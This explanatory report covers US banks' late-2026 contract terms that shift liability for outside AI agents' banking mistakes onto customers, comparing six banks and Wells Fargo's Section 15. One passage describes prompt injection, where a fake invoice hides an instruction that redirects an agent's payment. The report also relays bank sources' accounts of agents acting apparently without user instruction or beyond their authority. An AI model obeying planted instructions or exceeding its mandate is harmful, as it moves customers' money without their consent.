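# US banks' warnings that customers may be liable for their AI agents' mistakes

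## How does an AI agent get into a bank account?

In October and November 2026, six large US banks (JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citi, PNC, Citizens and Wells Fargo) told customers that they may have to bear the loss when another company's AI agent acts on their accounts. JPMorgan's new contract terms date from October 27 and Wells Fargo's from November 24, according to *Bankerna*, an article by Colliander (2026) for the Swedish business site Realtid. Collins (2026) writes in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* that customers are on their own if the agent makes a mistake or someone hacks it.

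An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for a user, such as logging in, clicking or paying. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, the trade group for US retail banks, excludes chatbots that only produce text and ordinary autopay from the term. Autopay follows a fixed rule, such as paying the electric bill on the 15th. An agent gets a goal, such as finding and buying the best laptop under $500 for a 13-year-old, and works out the steps. The customer therefore consents early and in general terms, and may hear about the purchase only afterwards. Kacy Kim, a marketing professor at Bryant University, similarly told WIRED that people approve goals rather than every click, Colliander reports.

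An outside agent comes from a company other than the customer's bank. *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* (Barmann, 2026) gives Meta's Muse as the example. Banks also have their own AI assistants, which they control and run on their own systems. Customers have queried Wells Fargo's assistant more than a billion times, according to WIRED. The autumn warnings mainly concern outside agents, and Citi's new terms do not apply to Citi's own agents.

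A customer can give an outside agent access to their money in three ways: by sharing their online banking login, approving a limited connection through the bank, or storing a payment card with the agent. The choice determines how much damage a mistake can do and how much the bank knows about it.

### With the customer's login details

In the simplest case, the customer types the username and password for their online bank account into the agent's app. The agent, which often runs on the AI company's servers, then opens the bank's website and fills in the login form as a person would. If the bank sends a one-time code to the customer's phone, the customer gives it to the agent, or the agent reads it from the customer's messages if it has access to them.

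An agent can also get into an account without the customer's password. The customer signs in, then lets the agent use the bank's website in that browser, where the session is already open.

Either way, the agent can do roughly what the customer can, including read statements, pay bills, send money to other people and perhaps order a wire transfer. A bank may require another code or the answer to a security question before some transactions, but this stops an agent only if it can't get the code or answer.

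Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that most banks' guidelines require people to log in to their own accounts, so an agent that uses a customer's password breaks the guidelines even with the customer's full consent. A Chase spokesperson told Mills that customers should not give their usernames and passwords to anyone. But Mills told CBS News, for *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, that in a lot of cases customers had simply given a username or password to an agent that the bank had not had a chance to vet.

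A customer can end this kind of access by changing the password or, with a browser agent, by signing out and removing the agent's control of the browser. Telling the agent to stop is less reliable. Deleting the app is also less reliable, because a copy of the password may remain on the AI company's servers. Neither of these last two steps automatically notifies the bank.

### Through a connection that the bank controls

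The customer can also connect an agent without sharing a password. The connection often goes through a data aggregator, a company such as Plaid or Finicity that links bank accounts to other apps with the customer's permission. The customer picks a bank inside the app, then goes to the bank's own page to sign in and choose which accounts to share. The bank then issues a token, a string of characters that the app uses instead of a password and that works only for the access the customer approved.

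Wells Fargo's *Connect Account Information Terms and Conditions*, last updated in September 2024, describe one such arrangement. The customer passes the bank's identity check, accepts the terms and confirms the accounts. Wells Fargo then supplies data to another company, which can include balances, transaction history, investment holdings, payments due, income information, tax data and date of birth. Because the connection supplies only data, an agent using it could tell the customer that a bill is due or that another bank pays more interest on savings, but it could not pay the bill or move the money.

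Mills found that most banks have authorized such read-only access or are moving towards it, and they already grant it to budgeting apps such as Quicken. But these connections may allow more than reading, depending on what the bank has switched on. Under the version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) that took effect in May, the bank could also let customers start bill payments from Quicken.

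The bank sees far more with this kind of connection than with a shared password. It knows which company has access to which accounts, and it can cut that company off without locking out the customer. The customer can end the connection by telling the bank which company and accounts to remove.

Wells Fargo keeps sharing a customer's data with the company behind an app until the customer tells the bank to stop, even if the customer no longer uses the app. The bank asks customers who cancel the company's service to notify the bank as well. Data the company already has remains subject to its own privacy policy.

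### With a stored card

A shopping agent pays at the merchant's checkout with a debit or credit card that the customer has saved with the agent or in a digital wallet the agent can use, so it doesn't need to log in to the bank's website. It can spend as much as the card allows, but it can't read the customer's statements or move savings to another account.

The risk depends partly on what information the agent holds. If the customer entered their ordinary card number, a thief who obtains it can try it elsewhere. In September 2026, a coalition of global banks warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*).

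Tokens reduce that danger. Paze, a checkout wallet rather than an agent, accepts Wells Fargo cards and uses a token service to replace the real card number with a different digital one, which goes to the merchant. Agents can pay with tokens too. In March 2026, an agent chose a merchant and bought a book with a tokenized Visa card, without the customer doing anything at any point in the purchase. Banco Santander called it Europe's first live end-to-end payment by an agent, according to *Agentic banking has already arrived and your fraud stack can't see it* (2026), a blog post by Callsign, which sells fraud-prevention products.

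The bank sees a merchant, an amount and a time, as with any card purchase. It doesn't know that software made the purchase unless the merchant, wallet or card network passes that information along.

Access ends when the customer removes the card from the agent or the wallet. Ordering a new card may not be enough, because under the May agreement Wells Fargo may automatically send the replacement card's details to Paze and the card network.

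### Why the bank often cannot tell the agent from the customer

A correct password does not show who or what typed it. In American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, Meena Athinathan, who leads banking at the consulting firm Cognizant, counts identity checks that happen only at login among the aging systems holding banks back. After login, a bank with such a system has little reason to check again who is using the session.

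Banks collect other clues. Wells Fargo, for example, tells customers it may record a session's internet address and device, the location if the device shares it, and patterns of keystrokes and mouse movements. How useful these clues are depends on where the agent runs.

An AI agent running on a cloud server connects to the bank from an unfamiliar machine, possibly in another state, so a fraud system may well flag it. The Consumer Bankers Association raises this as a problem for customers, because a tool that treats distance from home as a sign of fraud can block a payment the customer wanted. Loosening the rule would let more of those payments through, along with some made by thieves who also work from remote servers.

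A bank has difficulty telling an agent in the customer's own browser from the customer, because both use the same device and internet address. The bank can distinguish them only by behavior, such as the speed of the clicks or the path of the mouse, and its fraud models were trained on the behavior of people.

A bank that detects software operating an account must still find out whose instructions the software is following. Mills's sources said many banks generally cannot tell whether an agent's activity is user-directed. One bank executive described trouble distinguishing one agent from another, and an agent authorized by the user from one that has gone rogue. The records can look very similar whether a customer willingly shared a password or a criminal stole it.

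A Wells Fargo spokesperson told American Banker, according to Colliander, that customers can grant and withdraw an agent's permission outside the bank's systems, so the bank cannot always see when they do. Morgan Stanley has begun blocking outside agents from its platforms, according to Mills's sources.

### How account terms change

Because they have so little visibility, banks have turned to their account terms, the contracts they make with customers for an account or for online banking. A customer usually has more than one. At Wells Fargo, for instance, a deposit account agreement covers the account, and the Online Access Agreement covers the website and the app. Customers accept the Online Access Agreement by selecting "I Agree" or by using the service. If the two conflict, the deposit agreement generally takes precedence, but the Online Access Agreement does so on the terms and process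 of online access, where a rule about agents would most naturally belong.

Customers do not negotiate these documents. In the May version, Wells Fargo reserved the right to change the terms at any time and at its sole discretion, except where the law requires otherwise. It announces changes by posting the new text on its website, and may also send an email or letter. Under the contract, a customer who keeps using the service after the effective date agrees to the change. The new terms apply only to later transactions and claims, so the bank cannot use them to reassign an earlier loss.

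The autumn update worked this way. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) told customers that they did not need to do anything, and that the updated agreement would apply if they continued using the services after November 24. Terms on outside AI tools were one item in a list that also covered wire transfers and online statements. Under the contract, someone who opened the app on November 25 to check a balance had accepted those terms. Customers cannot strike out a clause they object to, so the practical way to refuse it is to give up online banking with that bank.

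Several of the clauses in the May agreement that make customers responsible for activity under their password apply only where law or regulation does not provide otherwise. Agreeing to one of these clauses does not by itself make a customer liable for a loss that federal law places on the bank. Either side can demand arbitration for most disputes about the online service, which could include disputes over this exception. Customers waive class actions, but small claims court remains open for smaller sums.

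### How many people let agents handle money

WIRED reports that Wells Fargo's new terms affect millions of customers. Probably only a small share of them have an agent. According to Colliander, Sucharita Kodali, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told WIRED in November 2026 that all of the firm's data suggested most people don't know what agents are, let alone use them.

The Consumer Bankers Association cites a 2025 study by the consulting firm BCG in which 81 percent of consumers expected to use AI in their shopping, and 42 percent would let AI shop entirely on their behalf in at least one product category. These answers are about what people would do, which may differ from what they actually do. They are also about shopping, and someone willing to let software choose a laptop may not be willing to give it the password to a savings account.

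Figures for actual use are much harder to find. Participants at a symposium the association held in fall 2025 largely agreed that companies had deployed payment agents only on a limited scale, and that rapid expansion was close. The association wrote in January 2026 that it was too early to say whether consumers had used the tools companies announced before the 2025 holiday season, or whether the tools had worked. Kodali's remark, ten months later, suggests that the expansion had not yet reached most households. Kodali still thought it reasonable for banks, which are cautious by nature, to act this early.

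## What do the banks' new terms say?

The banks announced restrictions publicly before they wrote to customers. On October 14, 2026, Bank of America indicated in a CNBC interview that it was limiting AI agents' access to consumer deposits. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that the limit will stay until the bank has worked out who is ultimately liable for a payment that an AI authorizes. The bank also wants a person to give approval before money leaves an account. JPMorgan Chase said on its third-quarter results call that it would block agents from client accounts. By October 19, Citi had said that it does not let outside agents log in to customer accounts or make transactions there.

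The messages to customers followed over the next five weeks. Colliander gives this order:

- October 27: JPMorgan Chase changed the terms for its digital services. On the same day, Bank of America warned customers against giving their login details to AI agents.
- Week of November 16: Citi updated its user agreement and PNC changed its terms. Citizens had emailed its customers by the end of that week.
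- November 24: Wells Fargo's updated Online Access Agreement took effect, with a new section on outside AI agents.

JPMorgan, Citi, PNC and Wells Fargo changed their contracts, while Bank of America and Citizens sent warnings. A warning doesn't add a clause to a contract, but the bank could cite it in a dispute as evidence that the customer knew the risk.

News reports differ on how much of the loss now falls on customers. Michelle (2026) writes in *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* that customers "could be held financially responsible" for an agent's mistakes. The summary of The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) says the banks make customers "fully liable" for incorrect transfers. Michelle's wording is closer to the contracts, at least at JPMorgan and Wells Fargo, because both banks shift losses to the customer only as far as the law allows.

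### JPMorgan Chase forbids outside logins

Colliander reports that JPMorgan's October terms bar third parties from logging in with a customer's details. Under the terms, customers who let an outside AI into their account anyway take on all the risks and losses, even when the agent does something they never intended. After a loss, this liability rule matters more than the ban, which the bank can't always enforce because it often can't tell that an agent has logged in.

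JPMorgan Chase's separate *Terms of use* for chase.com define an AI agent as software or a service that acts autonomously or semi-autonomously for a person or an entity. An agent may use the bank's systems only if it identifies itself as an AI agent at all times. It must "clearly and deterministically label all agentic traffic", which presumably means marking every request in a fixed way so that the bank doesn't have to infer which requests come from agents. If anyone asks whether they are dealing with a human or an AI, the agent must answer promptly and truthfully. The bank can block any agent at its sole discretion.

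Accurate labels on an agent's web traffic would make it much easier for a bank to tell the agent from its user. But JPMorgan makes the user responsible for making sure the agent follows these rules, and few customers can see the labels, let alone change them.

The website terms also make users responsible for the results when an agent misinterprets their instructions, carries them out incorrectly, does something unintended or exceeds its authority. This list does not include hacking. Someone who told an agent to pay a $200 bill would be responsible if it paid $2,000. They would also be responsible if it paid the right amount but then moved the rest of the balance into savings without being asked.

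Any other agreement a customer has with JPMorgan overrides these website rules, so for account holders the October ban on outside logins should take precedence over the more permissive website rules. The website rules matter most for an agent that never logs in, such as one that reads the public pages to compare mortgage rates. The page still lists August 2016 as its revision date, so it is unclear when the bank added the rules.

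JPMorgan's website terms are aimed at companies as well as customers. Anyone who uses the site to get data about an account they neither own nor have authority to use must cover the bank's resulting losses. After a data breach, these can include the cost of investigating it, notifying customers and providing credit monitoring. The bank treats accessing the data as acceptance of this duty, whatever the company has agreed with the customer. The duty seems to apply to an AI company whose servers log in to Chase accounts.

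The October change added to terms that were already broad. Under JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026), in the version last updated on March 18, customers accept the terms by using the service or by permitting another person or entity to use it for them. The agreement also presumes that the bank's records of a customer's instructions are accurate, and makes them "binding and conclusive" unless there is an obvious error.

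That presumption could hurt a customer whose agent has made a mistake. The bank records the order it receives, but not what the customer typed into the agent's app. If the customer asked for $200 and the agent sent an order for $2,000, the bank's record of $2,000 is correct. To show what went wrong, the customer would need the agent's history.

### Citi, Bank of America, PNC and Citizens

Citi has barred outside agents from logging in, but Albu reports that customers can still give certain open banking providers limited read-only access to their information. These providers are companies that receive account data with the customer's permission.

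In November, Citi added rules on who pays if a customer gives an outside agent access anyway. The bank treats everything the agent does as the customer's own act, according to *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, an article by 송 (2026) on the Korean news site Wikitree. Colliander, citing TechCrunch, writes that customers also bear the loss if the AI tool leaks their login details or someone hacks it.

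Citi's rule on leaks also covers losses that no mistake by the agent caused. For example, a customer might give an agent a Citi password and use the agent only to check the balance. If criminals later broke into the AI company's servers, copied the password and emptied the account, the customer would bear the loss under Citi's terms as TechCrunch described them, even though neither the agent nor the customer's instructions caused it. Federal law may still require the bank to refund the money, depending on how it treats a customer who has shared a password.

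Citi's new terms exempt its own AI agents, so the same mistake can have different consequences depending on who supplied the software. If an outside agent pays the wrong person, the terms treat the payment as the customer's own. They would not apply if Citi's agent made the same mistake, and liability would then depend on the rest of the account agreement and the law.

Less is known about the other three banks that acted before Wells Fargo's date. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the technology news site Paktechstan, cites trade reports that Bank of America has warned customers they are responsible for what an agent does using their login details. Colliander describes the message of the Citizens email as equivalent to the changes at Citi and PNC but does not quote it.

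### The six banks compared

A dash in this table marks a point that is unclear from Colliander's survey of the six banks and the other accounts above.

| Bank | May an outside agent log in? | Who bears an agent's error? | Who bears the loss from a hack? | Do the new rules cover the bank's own AI? | Do they yield to applicable law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | No | Customer | Customer takes on all risks; no separate mention of hacking | No, the October clause concerns outside AI | Yes |
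| Bank of America | Restricted; customers should not share login details | Customer | — | — | — |
| Citi | No, but some providers can get read-only data | Customer | Customer, including when login details leak | No | — |
| PNC | — | Customer, in general terms | — | — | — |
| Citizens | — | Customer, in general terms | — | — | — |
| Wells Fargo | Yes, at the customer's own risk; the bank may block an agent | Customer, even when the agent exceeds its authority | Customer, when someone manipulates the agent's inputs | Not in the section on outside agents; other clauses cover use by people the customer lets in | Yes |

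JPMorgan, Citi and Wells Fargo have much the same contract terms for when an agent sends money to the wrong place, but they differ more on access. At JPMorgan and Citi, giving an agent a password breaks the bank's rules. A customer who reports a loss must then admit to breaking them, which may discourage some customers from reporting quickly. Wells Fargo allows outside agents under certain conditions, so a customer can tell the bank about an agent without admitting to a breach.

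A federal limit on liability applies whether or not a bank mentions it, so the lack of a reported reservation at Citi does not mean that customers there have fewer legal rights. A dash for PNC or Citizens also does not mean that the bank would absorb the loss from a hacked agent.

### Wells Fargo's Section 15

Wells Fargo's rules are the most detailed of those reported and are mainly in Section 15 of its Online Access Agreement, headed "Third-Party Artificial Intelligence Agents or Agentic AI". The section applies to online, mobile and business banking, which together have roughly 70 million digital customers, according to Faisal. Faisal's quotations match Colliander's account of the agreement on the main points: who authorized a transaction, what the bank checks and what a customer must do to end an agent's access.

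The definition of an AI agent is very broad. Faisal reports that it covers software that acts for a person or business autonomously, semi-autonomously or even non-autonomously. JPMorgan's website definition includes only the first two. As Faisal points out, the third could include a bookkeeping script that runs on a schedule. Such a script makes no choices and may contain no AI. The section may therefore apply to people who use ordinary automation, though they could object that its heading refers to artificial intelligence.

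Wells Fargo treats any instruction from an agent as "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification". Colliander adds that the bank has no duty to check whether the agent had permission, and that the customer is responsible even when the agent goes beyond its mandate. Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay a plumber $480, and the agent picks another business with a similar name. The bank receives a payment order from a valid login, and under Section 15 it can treat the order as if the customer had typed the wrong name.

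Wells Fargo's notice to customers about the changes is worded more softly than the agreement itself. In the notice, the bank says it "may" treat requests from an AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. The agreement, as Faisal quotes it, doesn't include the word "may". The bank also describes the rules in the notice as "clarified", which suggests it thinks customers already bore much of this responsibility.

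The terms make customers solely responsible for monitoring their agents, keeping them within their authority and giving them accurate and complete instructions. The last duty is hard to reconcile with how people use agents, since someone who writes complete instructions for every step has already done most of the work.

Wells Fargo also says that it does "not monitor, screen, or review AI Agent activities", including the transactions that agents start. This makes most sense as a refusal to take on a duty to monitor agents, since the bank also reserves the right to block certain AI tools, which it can't do without recognizing them. The bank's fraud system may still catch an agent's bad payment, but if it doesn't, the customer can't use the contract to argue that the bank should have been watching.

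The disclaimer also covers agents that act on incomplete, inaccurate or manipulated information. One example is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a web page, message or file and the agent mistakes it for an instruction from its user. An agent that reads a customer's email to find bills might open a fake invoice containing a hidden instruction to send the money to a different account. The customer never sees the instruction, and the payment looks normal to the bank. Together, the disclaimer and the rule on authorization leave the customer with the loss unless the law provides otherwise.

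Wells Fargo can also require customers to register their agents, and it can change or limit the agents' access, Faisal reports. Registration would give the bank a list of which customers use which agents, which it doesn't have when customers simply share their passwords. Section 15 lets the bank require registration but does not itself make every customer register.

According to Wells Fargo's notice, a customer who connects an outside AI tool also authorizes the bank to share the information the tool needs to work. The AI company's own privacy practices and terms then apply to that information, so the customer has to read that company's documents to find out what happens to their transaction history.

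The liability provisions apply "subject to applicable law or regulation". For personal accounts, the main protection this preserves is Regulation E, the federal rule that limits a consumer's loss from unauthorized electronic transfers. Business customers have less protection because, as Faisal notes, the agreement states that the Regulation E liability rules "do not apply to business accounts". A freelance designer whose agent pays suppliers from a business account could therefore be worse off than a neighbor who uses the same agent to pay household bills from a personal account.

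### What Wells Fargo's terms already covered in May

Much of Section 15 resembles rules that Wells Fargo already applied to people. In the agreement that took effect on May 21, 2026, Wells Fargo let customers appoint delegates, who could view an account or make transactions on it. An aging parent might appoint a daughter to pay the bills. The parent was then responsible for everything the daughter did, including transactions "you did not want or intend", unless the law prohibited that. The parent was also solely responsible for supervising her.

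The bank's position on liability for agents is therefore a smaller change than it appears from the headlines, because it applies to software a rule close to the one the bank already had for human helpers. Even before November, the bank could have argued that a customer who gave an agent a password was responsible for the agent's use of it, because the May agreement already had clauses on activity under a customer's password. The bank would have had more trouble calling the agent a delegate or other authorized representative, since the agreement defined both as persons.

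The daughter had to enroll with the bank and use her own username and password, so the bank knew which actions were hers. It could restrict her to viewing the account or let her carry out specified transactions. If an agent uses the customer's own password, the bank can't separate its access or actions from the customer's in this way. Wells Fargo still holds the customer responsible, as it did with a delegate, but an agent can get access without the controls that made a delegate easier to supervise.

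Ending access was also simpler. The parent needed to send the bank only one message, saying that the daughter's authority had ended and asking the bank to remove her. The bank could then shut off her login, and her authority ended once the bank had had a reasonable opportunity to act. The sections on delegates did not require the parent to prove anything about the parent's dealings with the daughter.

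With an outside agent, the customer must first revoke the agent's permission, often in an app that the bank doesn't control, and then notify the bank. Wells Fargo also expects customers to keep proof that they revoked it, which is the clearest addition to what the May agreement required for delegates.

Wells Fargo's November update also made customers expressly responsible for what anyone they let into their accounts does through the bank's own AI-powered tools, according to the bank's notice. If a parent gives a daughter access and she words a request to the bank's assistant badly, the parent may be responsible for the result. The agreement's rules on responsibility therefore apply to the use of Wells Fargo's own AI, even though the section on third-party agents does not cover it.

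In one change that favors customers, Wells Fargo promised them advance notice of changes to the agreement that may affect them negatively. It's unclear how much this would help if the bank required people to register their agents. Section 15 already lets the bank do that, so it might not consider the requirement a change to the agreement.

### The dispute over proof of revocation

Under Section 15, customers are responsible for "properly and timely revoking any authorization" they have given an agent. They must keep evidence of the revocation and show it to the bank on request. They remain responsible for whatever the agent does until the bank receives notice. American Banker, which first reported on these terms, wrote that Wells Fargo appeared to be the first bank to tie a customer's liability to proof of revocation, according to Colliander.

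Under the contract, who bears a loss can depend on when the customer calls the bank. Suppose a customer removes an agent's permission on Monday and takes a screenshot, but the agent still has the password. On Wednesday it pays a bill that the customer had already paid, and on Thursday the customer notices and calls the bank. The contract leaves the customer with the loss because the payment came before the call, even though the screenshot shows that the agent had already lost its permission. The customer would have been in a much stronger position if they had called on Monday.

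Someone who stops using an agent may not think to call the bank. The notice Wells Fargo sent mentioned "your responsibilities for managing the tool's access," but customers had to open the agreement itself to learn that they must keep proof and that they remain responsible until the bank hears from them.

Elaine Duffus, a consultant at the information services company Wolters Kluwer, raised a harder case with American Banker, in which the customer has done everything right and can prove that the agent received an order to stop, but the agent carries on by itself. This could happen simply because a payment was already scheduled, or because one part of the software kept running after another part had recorded the cancellation.

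Customers who have not yet told the bank are still responsible, which is harsh but fairly clear from the contract. Duffus's question is harder to answer once the bank knows. The rule that customers are responsible until the bank has notice implies that their responsibility then ends. But Section 15 also makes them responsible for an agent that exceeds its authority, and the bank could argue that an agent does so when it ignores an order to stop.

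The customer has the better argument on this point. Once the customer has revoked the agent's authority, the agent has none left to exceed. Notifying the bank would also serve little purpose if the customer remained responsible afterward. Once notified, the bank can block the agent or make the customer set a new password, while the customer may have no further way to control the software. Still, a customer with a large loss would have to win this argument against the bank, probably in arbitration.

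Wells Fargo defends the clause by saying it can't always see a revocation made outside its systems. This is a good reason to require notice, because a bank can't act on a cancellation it doesn't know about. The rule for human delegates rested on the same idea.

It is a weaker reason to require proof, because if responsibility ends only when the bank receives notice, evidence of an earlier revocation doesn't end it any sooner. Under the contract, the customer with the Monday screenshot is still responsible for Wednesday's payment. But the proof requirement can hurt a customer who called the bank on Monday and kept no screenshot, because the bank could acknowledge the call and still dispute that the customer had properly withdrawn the agent's permission. The evidence may be more useful outside the contract, in a legal dispute over whether the agent had authority when it made the payment.

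Customers also depend on the AI company to produce the evidence. When someone removes a bank account, an app might send a dated confirmation, or it might only drop the account from a menu. Neither Faisal nor Colliander reports any rule on what form the proof must take or how long a customer must keep it. A customer could save a record and send it to the bank the same day, but someone who canceled an agent months ago may no longer be able to get one.

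## Why did the banks act in autumn 2026?

Some banks publicly warned about AI agents before any of the six US banks wrote to customers. On September 22, 2026, a different group of six banks published *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*, a report on agents that shop for people. The group's members were Bank of America, Capital One, Britain's NatWest, the Dutch bank ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank, according to Reuters' *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). Only Bank of America belongs to both groups, so the report is poor evidence that the US banks planned their new terms together.

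The banks wrote that customers were keen to shop with agents, but that the technology was developing faster than industry standards and consumer protections. People feared that an agent would buy the wrong thing, spend too much or lose their money to a scam, and they didn't know who would help them if it did.

Two of the risks were that an agent might ask for a customer's card details and type them straight into a website, or steer the customer towards a payment method with weaker protections. The second could also reduce the banks' income, because a card issuer earns nothing when the customer pays some other way. In *Крупные банки опасаются, что агенты искусственного интеллекта могут повысить риск мошенничества*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, Darth Sahara (2026) adds that the banks expected criminals to impersonate both agents and merchants. They also expected a surge in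 chargebacks, which reverse card payments that customers dispute.

The banks planned to ask policymakers to require disclosure whenever an agent takes part in a transaction, more openness about how agents make decisions, and safeguards for customer data. They also wanted consumers and merchants to be free to choose among AI shopping services, and those services to work with one another.

None of these proposals would make customers pay for an agent's mistakes. The banks described unclear responsibility as a danger to consumers. Later that autumn, Bank of America told its customers that they were responsible for what an agent did with their login details.

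Meta launched a personal assistant, Muse, in September. Darth Sahara writes that details of a serious security flaw in Muse became public at about the time the report came out, and that Amazon announced it was blocking the assistant. Pizzolato (2026), in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*, points out that fintechs and payment companies were already pressing ahead with agents while the banks called for standards.

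### Which banks blocked agents in October

JPMorgan Chase, Citi and Bank of America announced their October restrictions within a single week, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). That week the brokerage Charles Schwab also said that outside agents could not move customers' money. Schwab was blocking one agent, Muse, dozens of times a week. This is one of the few public figures on how often agents attempt access, and it covers only one agent at one company. It counts only the attempts Schwab stopped, so it doesn't show how many agents got through or whether anyone lost money.

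JPMorgan justified blocking outside agents by citing the risk of "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands, Albu reports. The bank is building its own tools to protect customers and will keep the block in place until those tools are ready. Bank of America gave a more practical reason. It is working with agent providers to prevent cases in which an agent moves money and the customer can't trace where the money went.

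Read-only access survived. PYMNTS found that the banks still let authorized connections read balances.

Sources differ on whether Wells Fargo is blocking AI agents. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* and fintech newsletter writer Beliūnas's (2026) *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* both include it among the banks doing so. Mills, whose Axios article Tom's Hardware was summarizing, named Wells Fargo among the banks racing to contain the risks, but not among those restricting agents. Her account fits better with the terms Wells Fargo adopted in November, which allow outside agents at the customer's own risk.

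### What the banks found inside accounts

On October 22, Mills reported that major US banks were detecting unauthorized outside agents in customer accounts, and that some of the agents seemed to be acting independently of their users' instructions. Beliūnas notes that the banks had begun blocking agents a week earlier. Mills's article therefore can't have prompted the blocks, though bank executives may already have known about the activity it described.

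"Unauthorized" here generally means without the bank's permission, even if the customer willingly shared a password. Regulation E's definition of an unauthorized transfer depends instead on whether the person who started the transfer had authority to do so.

The more alarming claim, from Mills's sources, is that banks had tracked agents contacting call centers or taking other actions that the user did not appear to have requested. But the banks couldn't see what those users had asked for. An agent told to get an overdraft fee refunded might decide to phone the bank. The call would surprise the bank and perhaps the customer, but the agent would still be following its instructions.

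Executives who spoke to Mills anonymously called the situation horrifying. Mills gives no figures for the number of agents, the accounts affected or the money lost, and no bank confirmed on the record that it had seen an agent act against its user's wishes. Sources said Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents, but the bank told Mills that it hadn't observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms."

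Schwab's blocks also suggest that customers were letting agents into their accounts, so this is fairly well established. There is much less evidence that agents were disobeying those customers, but banks were taking the possibility seriously. Mills's sources described "day after" plans for quickly securing accounts, or restoring customers' access to them, in the worst case. A month earlier, Crosman (2026) had written in *Banks batten down the hatches for rogue AI agent swarms* that banks needed to defend themselves as agents became faster and better at working together.

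### The cost of fraud and mistakes

The banks mainly cite safety. Each outside agent that holds a customer's password gives thieves another place to steal it from, and an agent that can make payments may pay the wrong person. Banks have a financial interest in preventing both problems because they have to investigate transfers that customers dispute and sometimes refund the money.

Other financial institutions share the worry. In Mastercard's *Encoding trust*, a majority of them expected fraud to increase significantly as AI agents do more shopping. This is a forecast, and Mastercard, which sells fraud protection, has something to gain from it.

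*Banks need to be at the table*, an opinion article in American Banker, warns that companies are building payment methods faster than ways to verify who, or what, is paying, as they did in the early years of online shopping. At that time, payment companies rushed to accept card numbers over the internet before they had good ways to check who was using them. The resulting fraud cost the industry billions, took years to contain, and led to 3D Secure, the extra identity check that a shopper's bank may require at an online checkout.

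The comparison supports caution more than it supports banks that want to keep agents out altogether. Online card payments became commonplace despite their early fraud. If payment companies had refused to accept cards online until they had solved that problem, they would have avoided a lot of fraud but also lost a lot of legitimate sales.

The banks introduced the blocks and the new contract terms because they were concerned about fraud and mistakes. The blocks stop agents from making payments, which carry most of the risk, and the terms set out who bears the loss if an agent gets past a block. None of the banks has published a figure for its losses from agents, so the size of the problem is unclear.

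### The difficulty of knowing who is acting

The banks may also have blocked agents because they have trouble telling agents from customers. Akoya (2026), a company that connects banks to other financial apps, lists what a bank would need to know: who runs the agent, under what authority it uses the customer's data, what limits its behavior, and how to revoke its access. Akoya writes that the bank can't answer any of these questions when the customer has simply shared a password.

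Akoya sells the kind of permissioned connection that would answer these questions, so it has an interest in the argument. Open Banker's newsletter article *Who Does the Agent Work For?* counts Akoya among the banking industry's defensive responses to the loss of customer data. The questions are still reasonable, and a bank investigating a disputed payment would need the answers.

This difficulty doesn't by itself explain why the banks acted in October. In June, two industry leaders had told American Banker's Digital Banking conference that fraud and identity controls weren't built for software acting as the customer. In January, Oliver Wyman's *Will AI agents separate banks from their customers?* had cited Adobe Analytics data showing that AI-driven traffic to US banking sites had risen 1,200 percent in six months. That figure measures website traffic, not account logins, and growth this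 fast often starts from a very low base, but it suggests that banks had some notice.

The release of Muse is a more convincing explanation for the timing. One of the world's largest consumer technology companies released this personal agent to the public in September, and the blocks followed within weeks.

If identification is the real obstacle, banks will probably let agents in once they can identify them. Daly (2026), in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, suggests that digital identities and better management of agents could solve many of the problems. The banks seem to be moving in this direction. Beliūnas writes that some of the banks blocking agents are helping to design an official way in for Meta, and PYMNTS reports that Bank of America is writing liability rules with agent developers. Several executives also told Mills that they needed to find a middle ground, because customers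 will want to use agents.

### The cheap deposits that agents could move

A less flattering explanation is that banks want to stop agents from moving customers' savings to better-paying accounts. US checking accounts pay an average of 0.1 percent interest, according to Albu, while AI assistants could automatically move the money into accounts paying between 3.3 and 5 percent. Someone with $5,000 in an average checking account earns about $5 a year, but would earn $200 at 4 percent.

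Most people know that they could earn more interest elsewhere, but opening another account and moving the money back whenever a bill is due takes effort. This inertia gives banks cheap money to lend. An agent could check rates for them every day, move whatever money they don't need and return it in time for the rent.

Albu cites a report by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo on what this could cost. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, which is 16 percent of their liabilities. Paying 3 percent on those deposits would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings.

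This is closer to a worst case than a forecast, because it assumes that the banks pay interest on every dollar. Customers will leave some of the money where it is to pay bills, and many won't use an agent at all. But paying 3 percent on just a tenth of these deposits would cost the banks almost $5 billion a year.

Albu reports that US lenders have been telling regulators that agents could move idle deposits into higher-yielding products, and that Wall Street executives have contacted the Federal Reserve about the rapid rise in people using agents for financial transactions. The banks' argument is partly self-interested, but they also use these deposits to fund loans, and Apollo's economist warned that losing them could affect the wider financial system. For an individual customer, though, keeping agents out immediately makes it harder to earn more interest.

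The survival of read-only access doesn't rule out this explanation. An agent that can read a balance can tell the customer about a better rate, but the customer must still make the transfer, and many people will put it off. Bank of America wants a person to approve each payment, which would have a similar effect. Both measures reduce fraud and preserve some of the inertia that keeps deposits in place, so they don't show which concern matters more to the banks.

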